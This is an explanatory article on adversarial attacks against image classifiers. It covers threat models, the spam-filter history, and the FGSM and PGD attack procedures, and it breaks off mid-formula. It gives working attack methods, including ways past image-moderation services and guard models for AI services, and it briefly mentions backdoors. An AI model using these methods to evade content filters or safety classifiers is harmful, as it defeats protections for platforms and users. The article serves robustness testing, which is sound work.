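# Disrupting image classifiers by altering pixel values, features and scale: how the manipulations work and how to test for them

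## How an image becomes a label, and what can be altered on the way

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on many labelled pictures. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still return a wrong label when someone deliberately alters the picture, sometimes too slightly for a person to see the difference. An adversarial example is an image altered in this way, so that the classifier mislabels it while the correct label stays the same. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original.

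Someone who controls the picture can change its label without breaking into any system, because the classifier computes the label from the numbers in the file.

### From file to label

When a program opens a colour JPEG photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, a decoder unpacks the compressed file into a grid of pixels and gives each pixel three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. That makes 36 million numbers. A typical network accepts only a grid of fixed shape, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks the photograph and usually crops its edges. This leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, about one for every 240 in the decoded photograph.

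Next, the software normalises the pixel values. It divides each number by 255, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Each colour channel has its own mean and standard deviation, which usually come from the training pictures and are the same for every image. For models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, the red channel usually has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. A red value of 128 therefore becomes (128/255 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 0.07.

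This arithmetic matters when reading published results because researchers report perturbations on different scales. A change of 0.03 is nearly eight of the 255 brightness steps on the 0–1 scale, but less than two in normalised red values.

The network then computes one score per class, and the program reports the class with the highest score. Many services convert the scores into confidences that add up to 1, without changing their order. The steps before scoring (decoding, resizing, cropping, normalising) count as preprocessing.

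### Two senses of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" for two different things. An input feature is one number the classifier receives, usually one colour channel of one pixel; the network above has 150,528 of them. A visible feature is a part of the picture a person can point to, such as a pen stroke, an edge or a wheel.

The crossbar of a handwritten 7 is one visible feature, but it may cover a few dozen input features, or pixels. A test that "removes ten features" could therefore remove ten scattered pixels, which nobody would notice, or ten strokes, which would erase the digit.

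### Scores and margins

The simplest classifier computes a linear score:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of input features, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. With two classes, a positive score gives one label and a negative score the other.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with values x = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5) on a 0–1 scale, and the classifier has weights w = (2, 1, −1, −2) and bias b = −0.4. The score is then s = 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the classifier returns the positive label, which we assume is correct.

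The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. When there are many classes, each has its own weights and constant. With two classes, the difference between the two linear scores is also linear, so s can serve as the margin. In the example the margin is 0.8, and an attacker has to push it below zero.

Adding the perturbation δ = (−0.3, 0, 0.4, 0) changes the score by w·δ = −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0, so the score falls to −0.2 and the label flips. For a linear classifier, the change in score depends only on the weights and the perturbation, not on the constant b or the original pixel values. A neural network's score is not linear, but a linear score usually approximates it well near any given image, so this simple model is useful for explaining attacks on much larger ones.

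### Three ways to measure a perturbation

How large was that change? There are three common answers, called norms.

- The L0 norm counts the input features that changed. For δ it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: square each entry, add, take the square root. For δ it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change. For δ it is 0.4.

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. Moving all four pixels by 0.15, each in the direction that lowers the score, gives (−0.15, −0.15, 0.15, 0.15). This also flips the label, since the score falls by 0.9 to −0.1. Its L2 norm (0.3) and L∞ norm (0.15) are smaller than those of δ, but its L0 norm (4) is twice as large. The norm therefore has to be specified for each test, along with the budget, the largest perturbation allowed.

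None of the three norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Brightening a whole photograph a little produces a large L2 norm but looks harmless. A single white dot on a dark face stands out, even though its L0 norm is tiny.

### Where the manipulations enter

Five kinds of manipulation recur in the research, and they act on different steps between file and label.

| Manipulation | What the attacker changes | Where it takes effect |
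|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pixel values | Many input features, each by a little | Scoring: many small shifts add up |
| Value scaling | All pixel values together, by multiplying or shifting them | Normalising: fixed constants do not undo the change |
| Feature deletion | Chosen input features, set to zero or another fixed value | Scoring: the information in those numbers is lost |
| Changes of width and shape | Visible features, such as strokes made thicker or thinner | The picture itself, before any preprocessing |
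| Resizing attack | The pixels that count most when software shrinks the image | Resizing: the small image differs from the large one |

An attacker who controls only the image has to deliver all of these changes in an ordinary file. The decoder produces only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of less than half a step disappears when the attacker saves the picture. Researchers often skip the file and alter the numbers just before the network receives them, which gives them finer control than someone uploading a picture would have. It also matters where a change is made, because a red value of zero means no red before normalising but the channel's mean, about 124 out of 255, afterwards.

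Attackers outside the laboratory seem to favour cruder methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that works partly from images. The investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal perturbation. The general rate of attacks can't be estimated from one product's uncertain cases, but these examples are a good reason to test simple alterations as well as mathematically refined ones.

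### Access, goals and accuracy

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the network's architecture. They concede that this is a very strong assumption, but testers make it to see how the system performs against the worst-case attacker.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. These may include a score or confidence for each class, or only the winning label, which gives the attacker less information. Vassilev and colleagues estimate that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model, whereas *Input threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community that publishes security advice, puts the number in the thousands. A tester judging whether a query limit would stop an attack should plan for the lower figure.

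Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, that even a black-box attacker knows an image classifier's task, knows that its input features are pixels, and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. Gray-box attacks fall between black-box and white-box attacks. In these, the attacker knows, for instance, the architecture but not the weights.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. With only two classes, there is no difference. Older security papers may use "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli, for example, use it for an attack on particular samples or users, and call an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class "error-specific".

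Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 940 succeeds on 400. Clean accuracy is then 94% and robust accuracy 54%. The attack success rate, as a share of the images attacked, is 400/940, or about 43%. Trying a stronger attack within the same budget could lower the 54% but not raise it.

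### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea of evading a classifier by adjusting its inputs is older than the neural networks now in use. Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on junk email in 2004, and they dispute the common belief that it began a decade later with image recognition.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The filter adds up a contribution from each feature of a message and compares the total with a threshold, so it uses a linear score like the one above. The paper calls the distance above the threshold the "gap", which is the same as the margin. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that together exceed the gap, and makes them only if getting through is worth more than they cost.

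Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn from test messages alone. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes their experiments in detail. They attacked two filters, trained on half a million labelled Hotmail messages, by adding words typical of legitimate mail to spam. They scaled the filters' weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights summed to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through.

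Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better, and with the right source of text, fewer than 150 of them were enough against either filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. In one filter, a single word had a weight of −0.63, nearly two thirds of what the median message needed.

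Biggio and Roli recount that from 2005 spammers put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise patterns to the images to defeat both.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought neural networks into this research with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial example". Given an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network return that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This resembles the spammer's search for the smallest set of changes that works, but measures the changes by distance. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This worked on every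 image they tried, in every network they studied, including AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs.

Their clearest numbers come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, equal to an L2 norm of about 1.6) brought its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. In another comparison, noise left the digits barely readable to a person, yet 51% of them still received the right label. Size alone therefore does not explain the failures. As with the dictionary words, the change must point in a direction that lowers the margin.

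Among linear classifiers, a much heavier training penalty on large weights raised the average perturbation needed to cause errors from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. The larger perturbation is expected because a change δ in the input moves the score by w·δ, which shrinks as the weights do. Perturbations also often carried over between models. Images that Szegedy and colleagues built against one network caused errors on 20.3% of attempts in a smaller network trained separately. An attacker with only black-box access can therefore prepare images on a substitute model, so keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection.

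Vassilev and colleagues note that a team led by Biggio independently found a similar optimisation method in 2013. They date the earliest known instances of evasion to theoretical work from 1988.

### What the standards bodies call it

NIST calls this class of attack evasion. Vassilev and colleagues list it as NISTAML.022, under integrity violations, and list black-box evasion separately as NISTAML.025. Since June 2025, NIST's catalogue entry for their report has carried a notice of an error on the page where the list begins, so anyone copying these identifiers into a test report should check for a newer edition.

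In a draft list of the ten main security problems of machine learning, OWASP (2023) put "Input Manipulation Attack" first, as ML01:2023, and described it as an umbrella term that includes adversarial attacks. Its later guide, *Input threats*, uses the term "evasion" instead, as NIST does.

Both bodies separate evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker makes the classifier itself faulty by tampering with the training data or the model before deployment. Evasion changes only the input and leaves the model as its makers trained and tested it, so inspecting the training data will not reveal the problem. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, then later adds the same pattern to an image to trigger the error. If a small sticker changes a classifier's label, the tester should check whether the model came from a trusted source before concluding that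 the sticker alone caused the error.

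## Deciding what the attacker can know, change and gain

A robust accuracy of 54% applies to one particular attacker, and another attacker could produce a very different figure. A test therefore begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, how often they can try, what they may change in the image, and what happens to the altered image before it reaches the classifier. A tester who skips this step still makes these choices, usually by accepting the attack software's default settings.

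### What the attacker gains

An attacker usually wants a wrong label because of what it leads to, such as a message delivered, a payment made or a photograph published. The threat model should specify which wrong labels would produce that result. Counting every wrong label as a success exaggerates the danger, because an untargeted attack on a classifier with a thousand classes can succeed by making it confuse two breeds of terrier, which may be of no use to anyone. But requiring one particular wrong label understates the danger if several would serve the attacker.

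The direction of the error matters even when a classifier has only two labels. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker alters harmless pictures so that a guard model, which screens what people send to an AI service, flags them as unsafe. The attacker posts the pictures online, and when other people include them in their requests, the service rejects those requests. The obvious test of a content filter, which counts harmful images that pass as safe, would not detect this attack.

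Some attackers get what they want without causing a wrong label. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry security staff, describes an experiment in which flat "phantom" figures of people made real self-driving cars stop. The cars were following their developers' policy of giving priority to human silhouettes, so a score based only on labels would show no failure.

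### What the attacker knows, and how often they can try

Assuming the attacker has full knowledge is cautious, but it can lead a company to pay for defences against an attacker it doesn't face. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their models' weights. It considers attacks prepared on a substitute model more realistic and more threatening, because the attacker contacts the real system only to deliver the finished image. Limiting queries therefore doesn't stop these attacks.

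Testers can't assume that the weights of an open-weight model are hidden from an attacker, because anyone can download them. The guard models Llama-Guard-3-Vision and LLaVA-Guard are both open-weight, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* treats white-box access to them as realistic. The tester should therefore find out where the model came from before deciding what the attacker knows.

"White-box" and "black-box" are also too vague for a test report. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that a "white-box" attacker has the training data in some papers but not in others. One paper's "gray-box" attacker matched another's "white-box" attacker. They recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. An attacker who has a model's weights but doesn't know how the service crops and shrinks photographs has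 only limited knowledge of the system, and an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the service.

The same applies to the number of queries an attacker can make. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam defences. The first checks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity; only the fourth examines the content of a picture. The first layer blocks rapid automated queries, and a blocked sender usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A test that allows thousands of queries, each returning a clear result from the model, gives the attacker far more information than a sender facing these defences would get.

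A low query limit doesn't guarantee safety either. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, and four teams got perfect scores using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning two-person team used the fewest queries but took 42 days, partly because it waited to see how its rivals did. A solo entrant used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The entrants altered web-page code rather than images, so the query counts don't carry over directly to image classifiers, but the results show that skilled, patient attackers can succeed with fewer queries. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that at least one gets through.

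The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a defender who can collect examples of a fixed attack can retrain the classifier on them. If the defender must commit to a model first, that model has to withstand whatever the attacker then designs against it. Results against a fixed attack are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against an attacker who can adapt to it.

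### What the attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the images they are free to submit:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker starts with a given image, and nobody may be able to see the change.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker starts with a given image and may change it visibly, as long as its content survives. People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping.
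- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine, such as a disguised face that has to get past both a camera and a guard.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may build any image that carries the required content, as spammers do with advertisements.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition.

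Published tests of defences mostly start from a randomly drawn image and allow any perturbation below a fixed norm. This setup doesn't match any of the five cases well. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every norm. Average results on random images may also understate the risk, because a spammer can choose a picture that already has a small margin.

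NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* notes that attackers rarely control every pixel of an image, but may be able to alter part of a physical object and often have less need to hide the change. A printed patch suits these attackers better than a faint pattern over the whole image.

The altered image then has to reach the classifier intact. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) names three obstacles: compression that erases small changes, software that detects attacks before the model runs, and people who notice the alteration. Of these, compression is the easiest to overrate as a defence. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light JPEG compression slightly improved the performance of detectors under attack. Heavier compression harmed the detectors more than it helped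 them, and the altered fakes generally still escaped detection. Testers should send their images through the real upload process, because a guess could overestimate or underestimate its effect.

### When the correct answer changes

An adversarial example must keep its correct label. Painting over a dog until the picture shows a cat is not an attack, because a classifier that returns "cat" is right. For some objects, the alteration must preserve function, so altered malware must still run and an altered circuit must still work.

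The reverse error is easier to miss. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took a handwritten 3 from MNIST and changed 20 of its 784 pixels, so that people read it as a 5. A model trained to ignore small changes can still return 3. They call this an invariance adversarial example, and the familiar kind a sensitivity adversarial example. Write f(x) for the model's label, O(x) for the label people give, and x′ for an altered image within the budget ε. Starting from an image that the model labels correctly:

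- Sensitivity error: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
- Invariance error: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives the image x a different correct label. If the attacker's budget ε is below ε*, every image within the budget keeps the correct label of x, and the model should ignore the change. If ε is above ε*, at least one image within the budget belongs to another class, and a model that gives every image within the budget the same label as x will misclassify it. Adversarial training with too large a budget trains the model to make this mistake.

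A better distance measure won't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any new image by finding its nearest labelled example. In one of their photographs, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.

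On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, researchers have used L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker draw new strokes in dark grey on the black background and fade the original white strokes to 0.6. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the digits apart.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often such changes alter the correct label. They found the closest training digit of another class, rotated and shifted it to line up with the original, and used it to build the altered image. One author also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. Changing about 26 pixels on average changed the label in 55 of 100 images. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic method changed the label in 37% of images and hand editing in 88%.

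The models that were best at resisting small changes did worst on these images. When changing a few pixels led people to agree on a new label, an undefended network gave that label 80% of the time, while a network designed to withstand such changes gave it 38% of the time. Another model was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set for changes within the L∞ budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is sound, but its accuracy figure is based on the original labels, which were no longer correct for many of these images.

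Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict an 8 in MNIST, though a person would hardly use it to recognise one. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the models' labels match people's more often.

Attacks on small colour photographs can also make the correct object unrecognisable within a commonly used limit on pixel changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested a record-setting model on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8 of 255 steps. The model failed on 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model, labelled these failures, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the correct object was no longer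 recognisable. Excluding those images raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

That correction probably makes the model look better than it is. The raters did not examine the 7,371 attacked images that counted as successes, and some of those may also have changed class. A tester should have people label a sample of both successes and failures without showing them the model's predictions. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human checks of altered images, starts with photographs that contain exactly one object from the class list and no apparent edits, which makes it easier to attribute the raters' doubts to the attack.

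Large changes need a separate test. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave the model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them.

### Three threat models

The table applies these choices to three examples. In the first, a buyer uses an image classifier to check a supplier's chip layout (a drawing of the shapes that a factory will print on silicon) for patterns likely to print badly. In the second, software reads payment amounts from scanned documents. In the third, a service screens uploaded photographs.

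| Choice | Chip-layout supplier | Sender of a document | Uploader of a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A flawed pattern passes as sound | The software records one chosen wrong amount | A prohibited picture gets any "safe" label |
| Knowledge | Limited: the design rules and a substitute trained on the supplier's own layouts | Perfect if the reader is open software, otherwise limited | Limited: labels, perhaps scores, but not the preprocessing |
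| Tries | Few with the buyer, unlimited on the substitute | Few real payments, unlimited on a private copy | Several per account before the service reacts |
| Permitted changes | Shapes added, moved or resized within the design rules | Marks on paper and changes in stroke width | Any visible change that viewers tolerate |
| Must survive | Design-rule checks and conversion to an image | Printing, scanning and clean-up of the scan | Decoding, compression, resizing and users' reports |
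| Validity check | The circuit still works and the flaw remains | People still read the original amount | People still recognise the prohibited content |

An apparent success may not count once the last row is checked. If the supplier's edits happen to repair the flaw, "sound" is the correct label, so an engineer or a manufacturing simulation has to check the altered layout. Similarly, a stroke that makes people read a 3 on a document as an 8 is ordinary forgery.

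A standard attack that makes small changes to grey values would not suit any of these cases especially well. A chip layout has no grey tones, scanning may erase faint marks, and the uploader does not need to be subtle.

### Do real attackers optimise their images?

This mismatch is central to a long dispute. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Researchers often cited altered stop signs that might fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

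Apruzzese and colleagues, who conducted the phishing study that NIST's report describes, counted the tactics used on the 100 evasive pages. The attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and stretched the logo on 11, sometimes combining tactics. In August 2022 the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

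This evidence shows that attackers use crude methods, but it is weaker evidence that they don't use optimised ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a given image. Their sample also came only from pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently, so it would have missed any optimised page that the detector accepted with high confidence.

More recent tests also support trying simple alterations. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to commercial image-moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They used seven basic alterations, such as blurring and added noise, without any knowledge of the models. Among pornographic images that each service had initially flagged, 6% to 44% passed after their colours were inverted, depending on the service. Scattering black and white pixels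 worked on 30% to 46%, with the noise limited so that the altered image scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. Because a formula produces that score, human raters would still have to confirm how many of these images remained recognisable.

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that future attackers won't be limited to the methods attackers use now. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, which show what changes would affect a model's score most, but suggests that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The paper assumes this, but it is plausible given NIST's low estimate of how many queries black-box attacks need. The search needs feedback from the model or a substitute, because random noise alone is much less effective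 than an optimised perturbation.

Weak tests have also made defences look stronger than they were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented new attacks that circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined, all of which had been accepted at a leading conference.

The strongest reason to run both worst-case and simple tests is that worst-case results cover only attacks within the budget. If no attack within a budget can change a label, no simple attack within it can either. But inverting a photograph's colours falls far outside a budget of 8 brightness steps, so a classifier could pass the worst-case test and still misclassify the inverted photograph.

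Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how often real attackers use optimisation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that detect network intrusions, still cites a lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* offers a plausible answer to Gilmer's challenge, because its attacker needs people to share the altered pictures without noticing anything wrong, but it describes a possible attack, not a recorded incident.

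Security specialist Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project, which aims to hide cars and people from surveillance software, may be the nearest thing to optimised attacks in public use. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reports tests of 31 million patterns and a significant gap between simulation and real use. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes a search by trial and error, a patterned Toyota shown at the Def Con security conference, and a crowdfunding campaign for clothing. The patterns are optimised but plainly visible, so a test restricted to imperceptible changes would miss them.

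The physical evidence is thin. *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports that the public demonstration was one test on one camera, without an independent audit. It also reports that no single pattern defeats all eleven models Swearingen tested. He keeps the strongest patterns private so that camera operators can't retrain their models on them.

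An authorised tester should start with easy, visible alterations, which real attackers are known to use, and then run the strongest optimised attack within a perturbation budget that human raters have checked. The test report should give the two results in separate columns, because an average could hide a complete failure under one kind of attack.

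## Small changes spread over many pixels

Changing every pixel slightly can change a classifier's score a lot, because the effects add up. The hard part is finding whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. An attacker with white-box access can calculate this from the model itself. Other attackers have to calculate it on another model or search by trial and error.

### Why tiny changes add up

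Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 grey pixels on a 0–1 scale as input, with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 for each pixel. The attacker changes every pixel by 2/255, or two brightness steps, darkening it if its weight is positive and brightening it if its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008, but all 10,000 together lower it by 0.78. An image with a margin of 0.8, like the four-pixel image in the first example, would only just keep its label, and a third brightness step would flip it.

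Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel is equally likely to move up or down by two steps, most of the effects cancel. The remaining effect typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 100 here, so the score shifts by about 100 × 0.00008 = 0.008. Noise would have to move each pixel by about 200 of the 255 steps to typically shift the score by 0.78.

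*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this explanation. If a classifier has n input features whose weights have an average size of m, moving each feature by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε·m·n. If m stays the same as n grows, this change grows in proportion to n, which would make large images especially vulnerable. If the weights' Euclidean length stays fixed instead, the change grows with √n. In either case, if the weights are equal in size, moving in the harmful direction changes the score √n times as much as typical noise does, which is 100 times in the example and about 388 times for a network with 150,528 input features.

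In a neural network, the linear approximation can hold fairly well throughout an attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. The score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that larger harmful perturbations line up less well with the direction that seemed most harmful at the original image, and that some point against it.

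Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on noisy images would help, and it hardly did. A network trained with random noise of the same size as the attack misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the network doesn't learn to resist changes in that direction.

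For the same reason, a successful attack is weak evidence of how often ordinary camera noise would cause an error. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) studies perturbations that range from pure noise to a fully adversarial direction, and finds that an attack's success only sometimes indicates the risk from less carefully aimed changes. Testers concerned with accidents as well as attacks should measure both attack success and the error rate under ordinary noise.

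### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The weights of a linear classifier show which way to change each pixel, and the gradient of the loss shows this for a neural network. The loss L(x, y) is a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct label y for image x falls. Its gradient lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. A standard procedure called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as classifying two images.

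The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the sign of each slope:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attacker computes the loss gradient ∇L at the original image x, adds ε to every feature with a positive gradient, and subtracts ε from every feature with a negative gradient. The attacker then clips the results to the 0–1 range. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong label and reverses the sign of each change.

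Discarding the size of the slopes is the right choice for an L∞ budget because every feature may move by up to ε, so even one with a tiny slope should move the full amount. For a two-class linear model, this gives the most harmful perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it on a simple model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

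That budget is large, although people can still read the digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white. For a photograph, a budget of one brightness step was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time. One of the digit networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few of these errors.

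### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the slopes once and trusts them all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. One run goes like this:

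1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every input feature at the current image.
3. Move each feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

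If a colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. With a step size of 2, four upward steps bring it to 108, and a fifth leaves it there. If the slope later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the attack starts to lower the value again, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step.

If the step size α multiplied by the number of steps is less than the budget ε, an attack that starts at the original image can't reach the edge of the budget, and the classifier will look more robust than it is. If α is close to ε, pixel values jump between the limits of the budget and the attack gains little over FGSM. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a single run climbs only one of them, so the attack is repeated from random starting points. It counts as successful if any run causes an error.

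Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of these settings on a digit classifier that they had trained to resist attacks. Its clean accuracy was 98.8%. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 lowered that to 95.6%, and PGD with a step size of 0.01 lowered it further:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

A similarly trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

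More computation soon stops making the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) likewise reports that accuracy drops only marginally when the attack runs for 1,000 steps instead of 100.

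A plateau like this shows that PGD has finished, but the classifier may still be unsafe, because some defences make the slopes useless without removing the errors. A proper robustness test checks for this. Repeated runs can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. The 2023 defence gives partly random answers and may reject an image, and its designers point out that even an unaltered image will probably be rejected at least once if someone submits it often enough. Counting any single failure as a successful attack would therefore include failures caused by the classifier's own randomness.

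### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD try to change the label within a fixed budget, while minimum-perturbation attacks search for the smallest change that alters it. A single run of a minimum-perturbation attack gives the size of the smallest change found for each image, called its distance. The robust accuracy for any budget is then the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose distance exceeds that budget. As with any attack, the result is only an upper limit on robustness.

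For a linear classifier, the smallest change needed to reach the decision boundary, measured in the L2 norm, is exactly the margin divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. In the 10,000-pixel example that length is 1, so a margin of 0.8 requires a change of 0.8, or 0.008 per pixel. DeepFool, an attack that Carlini and Wagner summarise, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary between two labels, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes.

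Carlini and Wagner's own attack searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

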